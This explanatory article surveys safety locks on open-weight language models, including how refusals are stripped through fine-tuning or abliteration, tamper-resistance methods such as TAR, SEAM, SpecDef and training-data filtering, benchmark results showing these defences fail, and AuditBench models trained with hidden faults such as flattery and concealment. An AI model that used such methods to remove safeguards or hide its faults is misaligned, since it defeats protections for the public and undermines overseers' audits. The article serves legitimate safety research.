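# Tamper-Resistant AI Models and the Case for Letting Users Modify Them

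## Why developers lock a model's safety behaviour and who objects

A safety lock is any technical measure that keeps the users of an AI model from changing its safety behaviour, such as its refusal to help with weapons, fraud or break-ins to computer systems. Developers want locks because people who can modify a model can usually also make it stop refusing. Critics object because researchers, clinicians and security teams modify models for ordinary work, and a lock strong enough to stop a criminal may also stop these users. The dispute matters more now that companies give away models that, on some tests, outperform the best commercial products of the previous generation.

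### Weights, fine-tuning and two kinds of access

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. A training program produces them by repeatedly feeding the model text, comparing its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusting the weights to make the next guess slightly better. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model and also change it. The usual way to change it is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a much smaller set of new data. An insurer might fine-tune a model on old claims to teach it the company's own categories. This costs far less than the original training. Shortcuts such as LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers alongside them, have made it even cheaper.

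The file of a hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and users send text to the model and get text back through an account. Some providers also sell fine-tuning of hosted models, but they run the training themselves and can look at the data first. An open-weight model is one whose file anyone can download.

The same model can be offered both as a hosted service and as a download. Amazon released Ergo, a model for programming and multi-step office work, on 1 December 2026. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can use it through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, or download it from Hugging Face, a public library of models, and run it themselves. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German guide to the model's licence and running costs, the smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes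 and needs at least four or eight current data-centre processors, depending on the type. That is too much for a laptop, but a university, a mid-sized company or a criminal group with a rented server could run it.

### What the safeguards consist of

Developers rely on three main kinds of safeguard to stop a model from giving dangerous help. One is trained refusal. After the main training, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it is likely to refuse similar requests. This behaviour is then stored in the weights, mixed in with everything else the model has learned.

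Filters are programs, separate from the model, that check what users send in and what the model sends back. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes how this works for Nova Forge models that customers run on Amazon's cloud. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) look for harmful content, and no human reads the exchanges.

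A developer can also leave harmful knowledge out of the training text. A model trained without papers on dangerous viruses can give a weapon-maker little help, even if it is willing to answer. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well safeguards survive modification, calls this approach ignorance-based and treats it as an alternative to refusal.

### What changes once the weights are out

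A company that hosts a model can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts, tighten a filter overnight when someone finds a way around it, or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses these controls. It no longer knows who has a copy or what they do with it, and it cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a correction.

Developers cannot rely on filters to protect a downloaded model, because the person running it decides whether to use them. Refusal behaviour and gaps in knowledge are part of the model itself, but the user can try to undo both. Hossain and colleagues define tampering as changes to a model's weights or internal representations, and they sort defences by when the defender acts: before release, while the user is fine-tuning, or afterwards, to repair the model. Acting during or after fine-tuning requires control over the fine-tuning, which only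 the user has with an open-weight model. The developer must therefore build any protection into the weights before releasing them. This is why some developers and researchers pursue tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives later changes.

Refusal, as developers usually train it, is easy to remove. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can be enough. Refusal can also be removed without fine-tuning. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal computation could determine whether it refused, and that removing this part made the model much more willing to answer. Practitioners call this removal abliteration.

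Fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a company that only wanted a better customer-service model may end up with a less safe one. Hossain and colleagues call this accidental tampering, to distinguish it from malicious tampering. When they attacked 21 open-weight models, at least one method worked on each.

Models with their safeguards removed are easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July the site held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Versions of Ergo with the safeguards bypassed took about a day to appear, and KIberblick reported on 2 December that they were already in circulation.

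### Ergo and Mistral Large 4

Stripping a model's safety behaviour matters more when the model is more capable, and recent models are quite capable. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights, on software tasks from Amazon's own businesses that the company had kept out of the training data. Ergo solved 65.4% of them at the first attempt. The current hosted models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 85.3% and 80.8%. Their predecessors, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, solved fewer than Ergo, at 40.8% and 55.3%.

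The gap is wider in science, which matters more for risks from pathogens. On Terminal-Bench Science, a public benchmark, Ergo scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9%. But even here Ergo, the free model, beat GPT-5.5, a recent commercial model that scored 6.3%.

The French company Mistral released Large 4, a model with a trillion weights, in two steps, starting with a hosted preview on 6 October 2026. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) described a plan for roughly three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before Mistral released the weights. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported their release at the end of the month. This order makes sense because the developer can still fix what the testers find while the model is only a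 hosted preview.

Mistral reports that the released version refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about computer attacks, up from 95% in the preview and the highest rate among the open models it compared. It adds that the model still helps with legitimate defensive work. Refusal rates like this describe a model as released and are a weak guide to what a determined user can get from it. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 refused 87% of requests in the same comparison, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts in simulated attacks.

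Amazon and Mistral both advertise the freedom to change their models. Amazon writes that customers want to "customize it with their own data", and Mistral promises customers the power to "own, customize, and control" their AI. Both companies also want safeguards. In its framework for frontier models, Amazon commits not to deploy its own models that exceed specified risk thresholds unless appropriate safeguards are in place.

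According to KIberblick, Ergo's licence lets licensees fine-tune, alter, share and even sell the model, but forbids them from deliberately bypassing its safeguards. That clause is effective only with people who respect licences. The altered copies on Hugging Face suggest that some do not, so a technical lock is the obvious next step for a developer.

### Who objects

Some people reject the premise that a model without refusals is a problem. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, calls the safeguards "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removal merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, grants that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but thinks that is different from handing out finished copies to everybody. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible,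 said he felt torn.

There is little evidence of actual harm so far. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does somewhat, but a month is short and attackers seldom disclose which software they used. Fasano and colleagues accept that the abilities that help attackers can also help defenders.

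The disagreement is partly about who should bear the burden of waiting for evidence. A developer who releases an unlocked model before gathering evidence cannot take it back if the evidence turns out badly. Locking the model first, however, immediately restricts users, mostly people who were never going to do any harm.

### A hospital laboratory

Suppose a hospital laboratory wants help reading genetic data from the bacteria and viruses it finds in patients. The staff need to know whether a new strain is likely to resist the usual drugs and spreads more readily than the last one. They have years of their own results to train a model on.

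The laboratory would also rather not send patient data to an outside company, which hosted services can make hard to avoid. According to KIberblick, Ergo is available in Amazon's European regions only through a global routing system that may send requests to data centres anywhere in the world. So the laboratory downloads an open-weight model and plans to fine-tune it on its own machines.

The safeguards now hinder the laboratory's work. A model trained to refuse may decline to discuss what makes a pathogen more dangerous, which is much of what the laboratory wants to discuss. If the developer deliberately left virology out of the training text, the staff have to add that knowledge through fine-tuning. If the developer has also made the model tamper-resistant, the fine-tuning may fail.

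A weapon-maker would want much the same change as the hospital, to get a model that knows what helps a pathogen resist treatment or spread and that answers without refusing. The training data would overlap with the hospital's, and the procedure could be identical. The two users differ in who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with the answers, but a lock built into the model's weights can't detect any of those differences.

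Legal terms do not remove the difficulty. The licence for Amazon's Ergo is a fair test case, although Ergo is a programming model and an unlikely choice for virology. For medical decisions, the licence requires human oversight, testing and notices to end users, all of which a hospital could manage. The ban on deliberately bypassing safeguards is harder to apply because it depends on intent. The laboratory would presumably comply if it trained on its pathogen data and some refusals faded as a side effect, but not if it chose the data to remove those refusals, even though the resulting weights might be the same.

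### Two older disputes

Owners of tractors, phones and medical equipment have had a similar argument with manufacturers for years. A manufacturer installs software that rejects unapproved parts, or reserves diagnostic functions for authorised dealers. Owners and independent mechanics demand a right to repair what they have bought, and manufacturers reply, among other things, that unauthorised repairs are dangerous. The comparison is useful because legislators and regulators have had to judge when that reply is sound and when it mainly protects the manufacturer's repair business. It is less useful in one respect, because anyone can copy a modified model without limit, while a bad repair affects only one machine.

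The other comparison is with Section 1201 of US copyright law, which bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Every three years the Register of Copyrights recommends temporary exemptions, and the Librarian of Congress adopts them. Whether or not the law covers a model's safety lock, the procedure is of interest as a long-running attempt to keep a general ban while exempting particular people.

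For the hospital laboratory and others in its position, the conflict is over whether the lock is justified, what exemptions it should have, and who grants them.

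## Whether a model can resist harmful changes and still accept useful ones

To serve the hospital laboratory and stop the weapon-maker, a developer would have to release weights that are easy to fine-tune on some subjects and slow or impossible to fine-tune on others. Researchers have tried several methods, and some leave ordinary fine-tuning almost unaffected. But independent testers have usually found the protection much weaker than its inventors reported. Also, most tests of ordinary fine-tuning use subjects that nobody would want to block.

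### Four conditions for a protected model

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for a successful defence against an attacker who can afford to fine-tune a model but not to train one from scratch. The paper calls a model immunized if it meets all four.

Resistance means that training on harmful data fails to make the model harmful. The developer chooses a measure of harmfulness, such as the score of a program that detects toxic text, and a limit that the score must not exceed. Under strong resistance the score stays below the limit however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance the attacker gets past the limit eventually, but only after more training steps than the budget allows. (In one training step, the program adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples.)

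Stability means that the protected model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks before anyone fine-tunes it. Without this condition, a developer could trivially prevent misuse by overwriting the weights with random numbers.

A defence has to generalize to harmful data that the developer has never seen, because an attacker will use different examples from the ones used to build it. At a minimum, it has to work against new examples from the same domain. A more ambitious defence also works across domains, so that one built with toxic text also protects against training on answers to questions about crime.

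Trainability means that fine-tuning the protected model on harmless data reaches about the same performance, in about the same number of steps, as fine-tuning the original. A model that needed ten times as many steps to learn an insurer's claim categories would fail this condition even if it eventually learned them as well as the original.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues call trainability optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. They want it anyway, partly for its value to research and business and partly because, if a defense blocks harmless training, people who want to do that training will feel pressure to break it. Any tool they make to break it would presumably work for attackers too.

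### The goal as a formula

Put together, the four conditions give an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_H \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} S\big(a(\theta, D_H)\big) \;+\; \lambda_B\, U\big(b(\theta, D_B)\big) \qquad \text{subject to}\quad C(\theta) \ge C_0 - \varepsilon$$

Here θ is the set of weights that the developer chooses and releases. The first term describes harmful fine-tuning. D_H is a harmful dataset, *a* is one way of training on it, and 𝒜 is the set of all the ways that an attacker has the resources to use. The resulting model is a(θ, D_H), and S measures how safe it is. The "min" selects the attack that leaves the model least safe, since an attacker needs only one that works.

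The second term represents a legitimate user, who fine-tunes the same weights on a harmless dataset D_B by an ordinary procedure *b*. U measures how well the resulting model does that user's job. The developer chooses λ_H and λ_B to set how much each term counts. The side condition covers stability by requiring that the released model's general ability, C(θ), fall at most ε below that of the unprotected original, C₀. Generalization matters because the developer does not get to see D_H.

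In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) state much the same goals. They call resistance to harmful changes "harmful inadaptability" and openness to useful ones "benign adaptability". Ideally, they want harmless users to do as well with the protected model as with the original.

Developers of defences seldom optimise directly for trainability on harmless tasks. TAR, SEAM and PATCHER, three training methods described below, all include some term meant to keep the model useful or safe as it stands, but none simulates a harmless user fine-tuning the model later. This leaves trainability to be checked after the defence is finished, and how much a good result means depends on which harmless tasks the developer picks.

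### Training against simulated attacks

One family of methods borrows from vaccination. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer starts by adding an ordinary safeguard, which can be a weak one, and then runs a cycle many times over, 750 times in the experiments on weapons knowledge:

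1. A program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. It measures how far the attack succeeded and estimates how the weights should have differed for the attack to fail.
3. It runs the current weights on harmless text and penalises any drift in the model's predictions or internal states.
4. It adjusts the weights in a direction that combines both results, with the attack counting three or four times as much as the harmless text.

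The measure used in the second step mattered a great deal. An earlier approach tried to maximize the attacker's error, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that this obstructed the simulated attacker for a few steps before the attack recovered. They got better results by training the model so that an attacked copy would spread its guesses as evenly as possible and stay uncertain throughout the attack.

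The researchers tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, using multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark. The questions cover biology, chemistry and computer security, and serve as a proxy for weapons knowledge without containing the dangerous parts. Random guessing scores 25%. The unprotected model scored 70.5% on the biology questions. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, the model averaged 61.3% with the best earlier defence and 35.2% with TAR.

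The locks reduced the model's general ability. On MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy on subjects unrelated to the blocked one fell from 67.3% to 54.7% with the biology lock and from 68.2% to 60.7% with the computer-security lock. The average loss across the three locks was 10.6 percentage points. This loss is present before any user modifies the model, so a hospital or an insurer would start with a worse model regardless of how it planned to use it.

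Each of those locks covers one subject. A version meant to protect refusals in general did less well. Attacks got harmful answers from it 63.9% of the time after tampering, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Its score on a conversation test had also dropped from 8.1 to 6.3.

A 64-step simulation is also short compared with what a real attacker can run. Longer simulations take a lot of compute, because TAR needs a fresh simulated attack for every adjustment of the weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a method called PATCHER that uses less compute. PATCHER simulates one long attack, records the total shift in the weights, and reuses that shift for many adjustments. During these adjustments, it trains the model to keep giving safe answers even with the shift added.

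The results depend heavily on the attacker's data. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. After fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, the PATCHER model gave harmful answers to 18.2% of the prompts in a standard test, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on another dataset, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%, so PATCHER gave little extra protection. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in all of these comparisons. The paper reports that PATCHER models remain useful for later harmless fine-tuning.

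### Making further training slow or self-defeating

Other methods change how the weights respond to training. For each batch of examples, a training program computes a gradient, the direction to move the weights to reduce the error on those examples. An attacker who trains a model on harmful examples relies on this gradient to make the model better at harmful tasks. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes a method called SEAM, which is designed so that following the harmful gradient damages the model instead.

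SEAM trains the model until the gradients for harmful and harmless examples point in opposite directions, so that every step that reduces the error on harmful answers increases the error on everything else. To do this, it minimizes a loss that includes the similarity of the two gradients. A second term in the loss raises the model's error on harmful answers, so that an attacker has to take more training steps and does more damage to the model along the way. A third term trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests.

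The SEAM model had low harmfulness scores after a mild attack. After a strong attack, its average on four general-ability tests fell from about 51% to below 30%, and its scores on some of them were close to chance. None of the attacks tested produced a model that was both harmful and useful.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the protected model on four harmless tasks and compared it with the original, in this case the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2:

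| Harmless fine-tuning task | Unprotected model | SEAM model |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting film reviews into positive and negative | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Sorting news items by topic | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| Following general instructions | 40.4% | 43.7% |

On this evidence, the lock barely hinders harmless users. But the tasks tested were film reviews, news and school mathematics, which are about as different from the harmful data as tasks can be.

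A blunter method obstructs every kind of training. Fine-tuning is like walking downhill in fog, where the program checks the slope underfoot and takes a step. Long steps are safe on gently curving ground, but in a narrow ravine a long step lands high on the opposite wall, so the program must take tiny ones. If L is the sharpest curvature in the landscape, the longest safe step is roughly 1/L, so the number of steps needed rises with L. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a defense based on this principle, called SpecDef.

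SpecDef multiplies the largest components of a few weight matrices by a factor of thousands or millions, which makes L enormous, and adjusts other parts of the model so that its answers stay the same. Any training step long enough to have an effect now wrecks the model. The procedure runs once, before release, and took under 15 seconds for ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights. With a high enough factor, ordinary fine-tuning broke down at every setting the team tried, while scores on general tests changed by about a percentage point at most.

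Rosati, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef's lock prevents training on any data. SpecDef therefore scores well on the formula's first term by giving up the second. A hospital could use such a model as released but could not train it further. The researchers hope that later work can limit the effect to particular kinds of data.

Two methods from the second half of 2026 attempt a compromise. BECON, presented in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), is meant to slow harmful fine-tuning without hindering harmless fine-tuning. Its developers tested trainability on film reviews, news topics and school mathematics. They found that useful ability survived in several settings, but that stronger resistance clearly reduced overall performance. They say BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

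*Gradient Immunity* (2026) assumes a different kind of release, in which the provider leaves most of the weights open for anyone to train and protects a small part that matters for safety, for example by freezing or encrypting it. That would suit harmless users well. However, the study considers only an attacker with one large graphics processor and about a hundred harmful examples. It leaves out attacks that delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, on the grounds that these take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. A developer releasing a file that anyone can download and edit would most need to worry about those attacks.

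### Leaving the knowledge out

All the methods so far start from a finished model that already contains the knowledge or could easily express it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tested the effect of removing the material from the training text, using a two-stage filter. A program first checks every document against a list of technical terms and passes any with fewer than two of them, which clears more than 90% of the documents. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, then checks the rest and rejects those that look too close to biological weapons. The filter used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

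The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42% of the main training text. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using 305 million tokens (word fragments) of scientific text over about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models still had less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. Defences added after training had failed more than ten times sooner.

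Filtering blocks one subject and leaves the rest of the model open to change. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, and harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge of the blocked biology. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful topics, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning. For a company worried about accidentally damaging a safeguard, filtering's durability is probably the most encouraging result in the field.

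A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance by connecting it to a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped with that, but no combination of defenses withstood every attack in the study. Filtering also seems to keep models from learning facts, but not behaviors such as rudeness. Other groups had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help from almost any text, while precise technical knowledge comes from a small set of documents.

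### What independent tests found

A team that develops a defence also chooses the attacks to test it against, and may miss the ones that matter. TamperBench, the test suite by Hossain and colleagues, removes some of that choice. They tested 21 models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, two accidental and seven malicious. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging.

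An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general exam. Without this limit, the search produced a version of one model, Qwen3-8B, that readily answered harmful requests but whose exam score had fallen from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged can look dangerous, but it is unlikely to give anyone much practical help.

The harmfulness score ran from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. Within the 10% limit, the worst attack on each of the 21 models pushed its score above 0.74. Among the added defences, TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But it also reduced the model's exam score before any attack to about 0.18, from 0.45 without the defence. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of that drop, and wrong answers accounted for the rest.

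The team also rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied each to three models. Two of them cut the Llama models' exam scores to below 0.1 without preventing high harmfulness. Four others left average harmfulness under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the three models. One of those four, SDD, is designed, like SEAM, to make a model give poor answers after harmful training. SEAM was not among the seven.

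Hossain and colleagues also tested a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, which is closer to what might happen to a careless company. A defence called Booster, with its settings tuned for that attack, reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The benefit did not carry over to every model, and it disappeared under the full-strength attack.

In a smaller trial, two models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as their 8-billion-weight relatives. TamperBench has not yet tested defences that rely on a model's ignorance, so its results do not apply to filtering.

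Tests beyond this benchmark have also found defences weaker than claimed. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Stephen Casper and others, who found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when outside teams attacked them. In a 2026 version of that review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and his co-authors call for reassessing current methods of making a model permanently forget a subject. They suggest training against a wider variety of attacks and note that nobody has yet thoroughly compared all the types of method.

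Part of the explanation may be that a defence becomes tailored to the particular attack its developer simulated. Li and colleagues tested four methods, mostly on image models, and found that protection weakened substantially when the real attacker differed from the simulated one. In many cases, the protected model relearned the harmful skill nearly as well as an unprotected one.

Filtering has done worse in outside tests than in the original one. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues included the strictly filtered model in a comparison of older defences. At one setting, it passed 60% on the biology questions after about 126 steps, far fewer than the 10,000 in the original test. For that test, O'Brien and colleagues had removed questions that a model could guess from the answer options alone, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

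In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. They gave a filtered model a preparation that took little compute and left its answers unchanged. The model then relearned about as fast as the unfiltered one, reaching 69.3% accuracy on its training material after 293 steps, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. Without the preparation, the filtered model reached 58.5%. The conclusion is strong given that it rests on one pair of models and three runs of each experiment. On material held back from training, the filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one, 54.0% against 60.0%, though the runs varied enough that the gap could be partly chance. Still, 10,000 steps no longer looks like a safe estimate of the resistance filtering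 provides.

### When the harmful and the harmless overlap

The discussion so far assumes that harmful training differs from harmless training, so a lock could in principle treat them differently. Training a model to write film reviews is different from training it to help make bombs, but the line between harmful and harmless training is less clear in virology.

Take the extreme case, in which the hospital laboratory and the weapon-maker use identical data and identical settings. They end up with identical weights. Let K be the share of virology questions that the resulting model answers correctly. The laboratory's score U is then K. If safety means ignorance of virology, the safety score S is 1 − K. The two terms of the formula add up to

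$$\lambda_H(1-K) + \lambda_B K$$

and all the developer can influence is K. If λ_H is the larger number, the best choice is K = 0, and the laboratory gets nothing. If λ_B is larger, the best choice is K = 1, and there is no point in having a lock. A cleverer training method does not change that.

Real datasets overlap only in part. The extent of the overlap matters in practice, but the published tests do not measure it. To show that filtering leaves harmless biology intact, O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on school and college biology. They left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap so much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. That is a reasonable way to test a filter, but it means that their finding of no lost ability does not cover the hospital's subject.

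The blocked material includes much that a doctor might need. One sample question in the WMDP biology test is about which viral vector (a virus adapted to carry genes into cells) works in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapy researcher would want a model to know. The strict version of the filter, which rejects any document containing two listed terms, must also have removed a lot of ordinary medical writing, since "pathogen" is on the list.

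Computer security has the same problem. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, and an analyst who wants to close the flaw has to understand the exploit about as well as its author did. Even before any attack, the computer-security lock by Tamirisa and colleagues reduced the model's score on the WMDP security questions from 46.4% to 23.6%, which is no better than guessing. They intended that result, but it would make the model useless for part of a security team's work. The reported 7.5-point drop in general ability doesn't include this loss, because they measured general ability only on unrelated subjects.

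Wang and colleagues offer some direct evidence on whether harmful and harmless training differ inside a model. They plotted gradients for 100 batches of each kind of example. The two groups differed clearly along the main axis of variation in every model. On the next two axes they were mixed together in the unprotected model, which Wang and colleagues see as part of the reason harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals. In the model protected with SEAM, the groups were separate on those axes too. The harmless examples were general instructions, though, and a plot comparing harmful biology with hospital biology might look quite different.

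Separating useful changes from harmful ones is more promising for refusals than for knowledge. A user may want a model to stop refusing innocent questions that sound dangerous, and it can do so without changing how it responds to dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a SEAM model on 2,000 sensitive but harmless prompts. Its wrongful refusals fell from 16% to 8% of safe prompts, while it still refused 98% of unsafe ones. The unprotected model did worse on both measures after the same fine-tuning, refusing 90% of unsafe prompts and 14% of safe ones. A SEAM model would therefore help a laboratory that only needs its model to be less cautious, but not one that needs expert answers on what makes a pathogen spread, because the developer meant to block those answers.

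O'Brien and colleagues admit that trying to define harm precisely tends to leave grey areas, so they used an existing benchmark as their definition instead. Most of the field does something similar. A benchmark is convenient for comparing methods, but someone still has to decide whether its questions concern weapon-making or laboratory work. How much of the disputed knowledge researchers, clinicians and security teams need depends on their work.

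### What theory rules out, and whether cost is enough

According to Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, nobody knows how to permanently prevent open weights from being trained. In terms of the four conditions, strong resistance does not exist yet, and researchers are competing to improve weak resistance.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also proved a limit on locks that work only by slowing down training. An attacker who understands such a lock can restore the original speed, using resources that grow in proportion to the size of the model. Strengthening the lock helps very little, because the resources the attacker needs rise only with the logarithm of the lock's strength. In a test on a model with 360 million weights, the attacker had to work with a model about four times as large to defeat one setting of SpecDef. When the team made the lock a hundred times stronger, the attacker needed a model about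 ten times as large. Even then, the attack took 9.3 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. The proof relies on some standard assumptions about how networks are built, and the team extended it to the common designs.

Removing knowledge from a model does not guarantee that it will relearn slowly, even though this result seems not to apply to a filtered model, which lacks the information altogether rather than being slow to use it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues show that measuring how much information about a subject a model's weights contain is not enough on its own to certify a minimum number of training steps before the model relearns that subject. Two versions of a model can contain the same information and give the same answers yet learn at very different speeds, so any certificate based on information has to hold for the fastest version. They construct a simple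 model that contains no information about the blocked task and learns it in a single step.

A chemist who has never read about virology will learn it faster than a lawyer, because the chemist already knows much of what the subject requires. A general-purpose model trained on the rest of science has the same advantage. The theorem does not settle whether filtering slows relearning in practice, but it shows that a developer cannot infer slow relearning from missing information and would have to demonstrate it by other means.

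Defenders of these methods reasonably argue that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable, if breaking it costs more than most attackers can pay. O'Brien and colleagues concede that computing power is a poor barrier. Their own 10,000-step attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more for very little money. They see the price of data as a more promising barrier. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and those are a fairly harmless substitute for the dangerous material an attacker would need. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time, but they add that nobody knows how well a cheaper, sloppier dataset would work.

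The cost argument is strongest where there is no determined attacker. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish safety, by which they mean preventing accidents and casual misuse, from security against deliberate attackers. They consider a lock of this kind practically useful for safety, but expect even an expensive one to deter only attackers with little skill or money, and certainly not a government with a weapons programme. The TamperBench results fit that distinction, since one defence did well in some cases against slightly contaminated training data, but none withstood a serious attack.

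The value of such an imperfect lock depends on who is likely to attack it and how much it hinders everyone else. Its defenders assume that each attacker has to break the lock, but with open weights only the first one does. Once someone has uploaded an unlocked copy to Hugging Face, other attackers can simply download it, while a hospital that respects the licence still faces the full lock.

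## What researchers, clinicians and security teams need to change

How much tamper resistance hinders legitimate users depends on what they want to change. Most of the published evidence is about hosted models refusing reasonable questions, a problem users can often deal with without changing the model's weights. Fewer needs require fine-tuning, and the clearest examples come from safety research and laboratory work on pathogens.

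### Four kinds of change

Some users add knowledge or skills to a model, for example by training it to read a hospital's own sequencing results. Others change its style or format, so that it writes discharge letters in the hospital's standard layout. A security team may want to relax refusals in one field, so that the model discusses malware freely but still declines to help with fraud. Safety researchers sometimes remove the safeguards altogether, or train in a fault on purpose, because they are studying the safeguards.

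A lock can hinder one of these changes without affecting another. The table is based on the assumption that each lock works as its developers intended, which is optimistic given how such locks have performed in independent tests.

| Change | Lock on refusals, such as SEAM | Lock on one subject, such as filtered training data | Lock on all training, such as SpecDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding knowledge or skill | Little effect on harmless subjects | Obstructed within the blocked subject | Obstructed |
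| Changing style or format | Little effect | Little effect | Obstructed |
| Relaxing refusals in one field | Possible for harmless questions that sound dangerous | Possible, but the model still lacks the knowledge | Obstructed |
| Removing safeguards to study them | Obstructed | Refusals can go, but the missing knowledge stays missing | Obstructed |

Tamper resistance rarely interferes with changes to a model's style, which users can often make with a well-written prompt anyway. It interferes with adding knowledge only on the subjects it covers. Such conflicts could become more common, since the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review for governments, also cites evidence in favour of filtering.

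There is clear demand for models without any safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models, and most of the rest held compressed copies. On GitHub, where programmers share code, 1,643 applications built in such a model, recommended one or used one by default. The users could be penetration testers, novelists or fraudsters, so the demand is hard to interpret from these counts alone.

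### Safety researchers

Researchers need a deceptive model to check whether their tests would detect one. They build their own because they wouldn't know for certain what a naturally occurring one was hiding. They call these "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight Meta model with 70 billion weights. Each version has one of 14 hidden faults, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secret loyalty to a particular country. The team fine-tuned some versions on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the fault, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing it. In a second round, they trained the models not to disclose their faults.

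An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at the model's fault. When it could only use ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that inspected the model's internal workings did worse than the best prompting tools.

Nobody could have built these 56 models through an ordinary account. A prompt can tell a model to flatter users, but the flattery lasts only as long as the prompt and reveals little about faults trained into the weights. But the most successful tools for auditing the finished models needed only the models' inputs and outputs, so they would have worked even if the weights had been locked.

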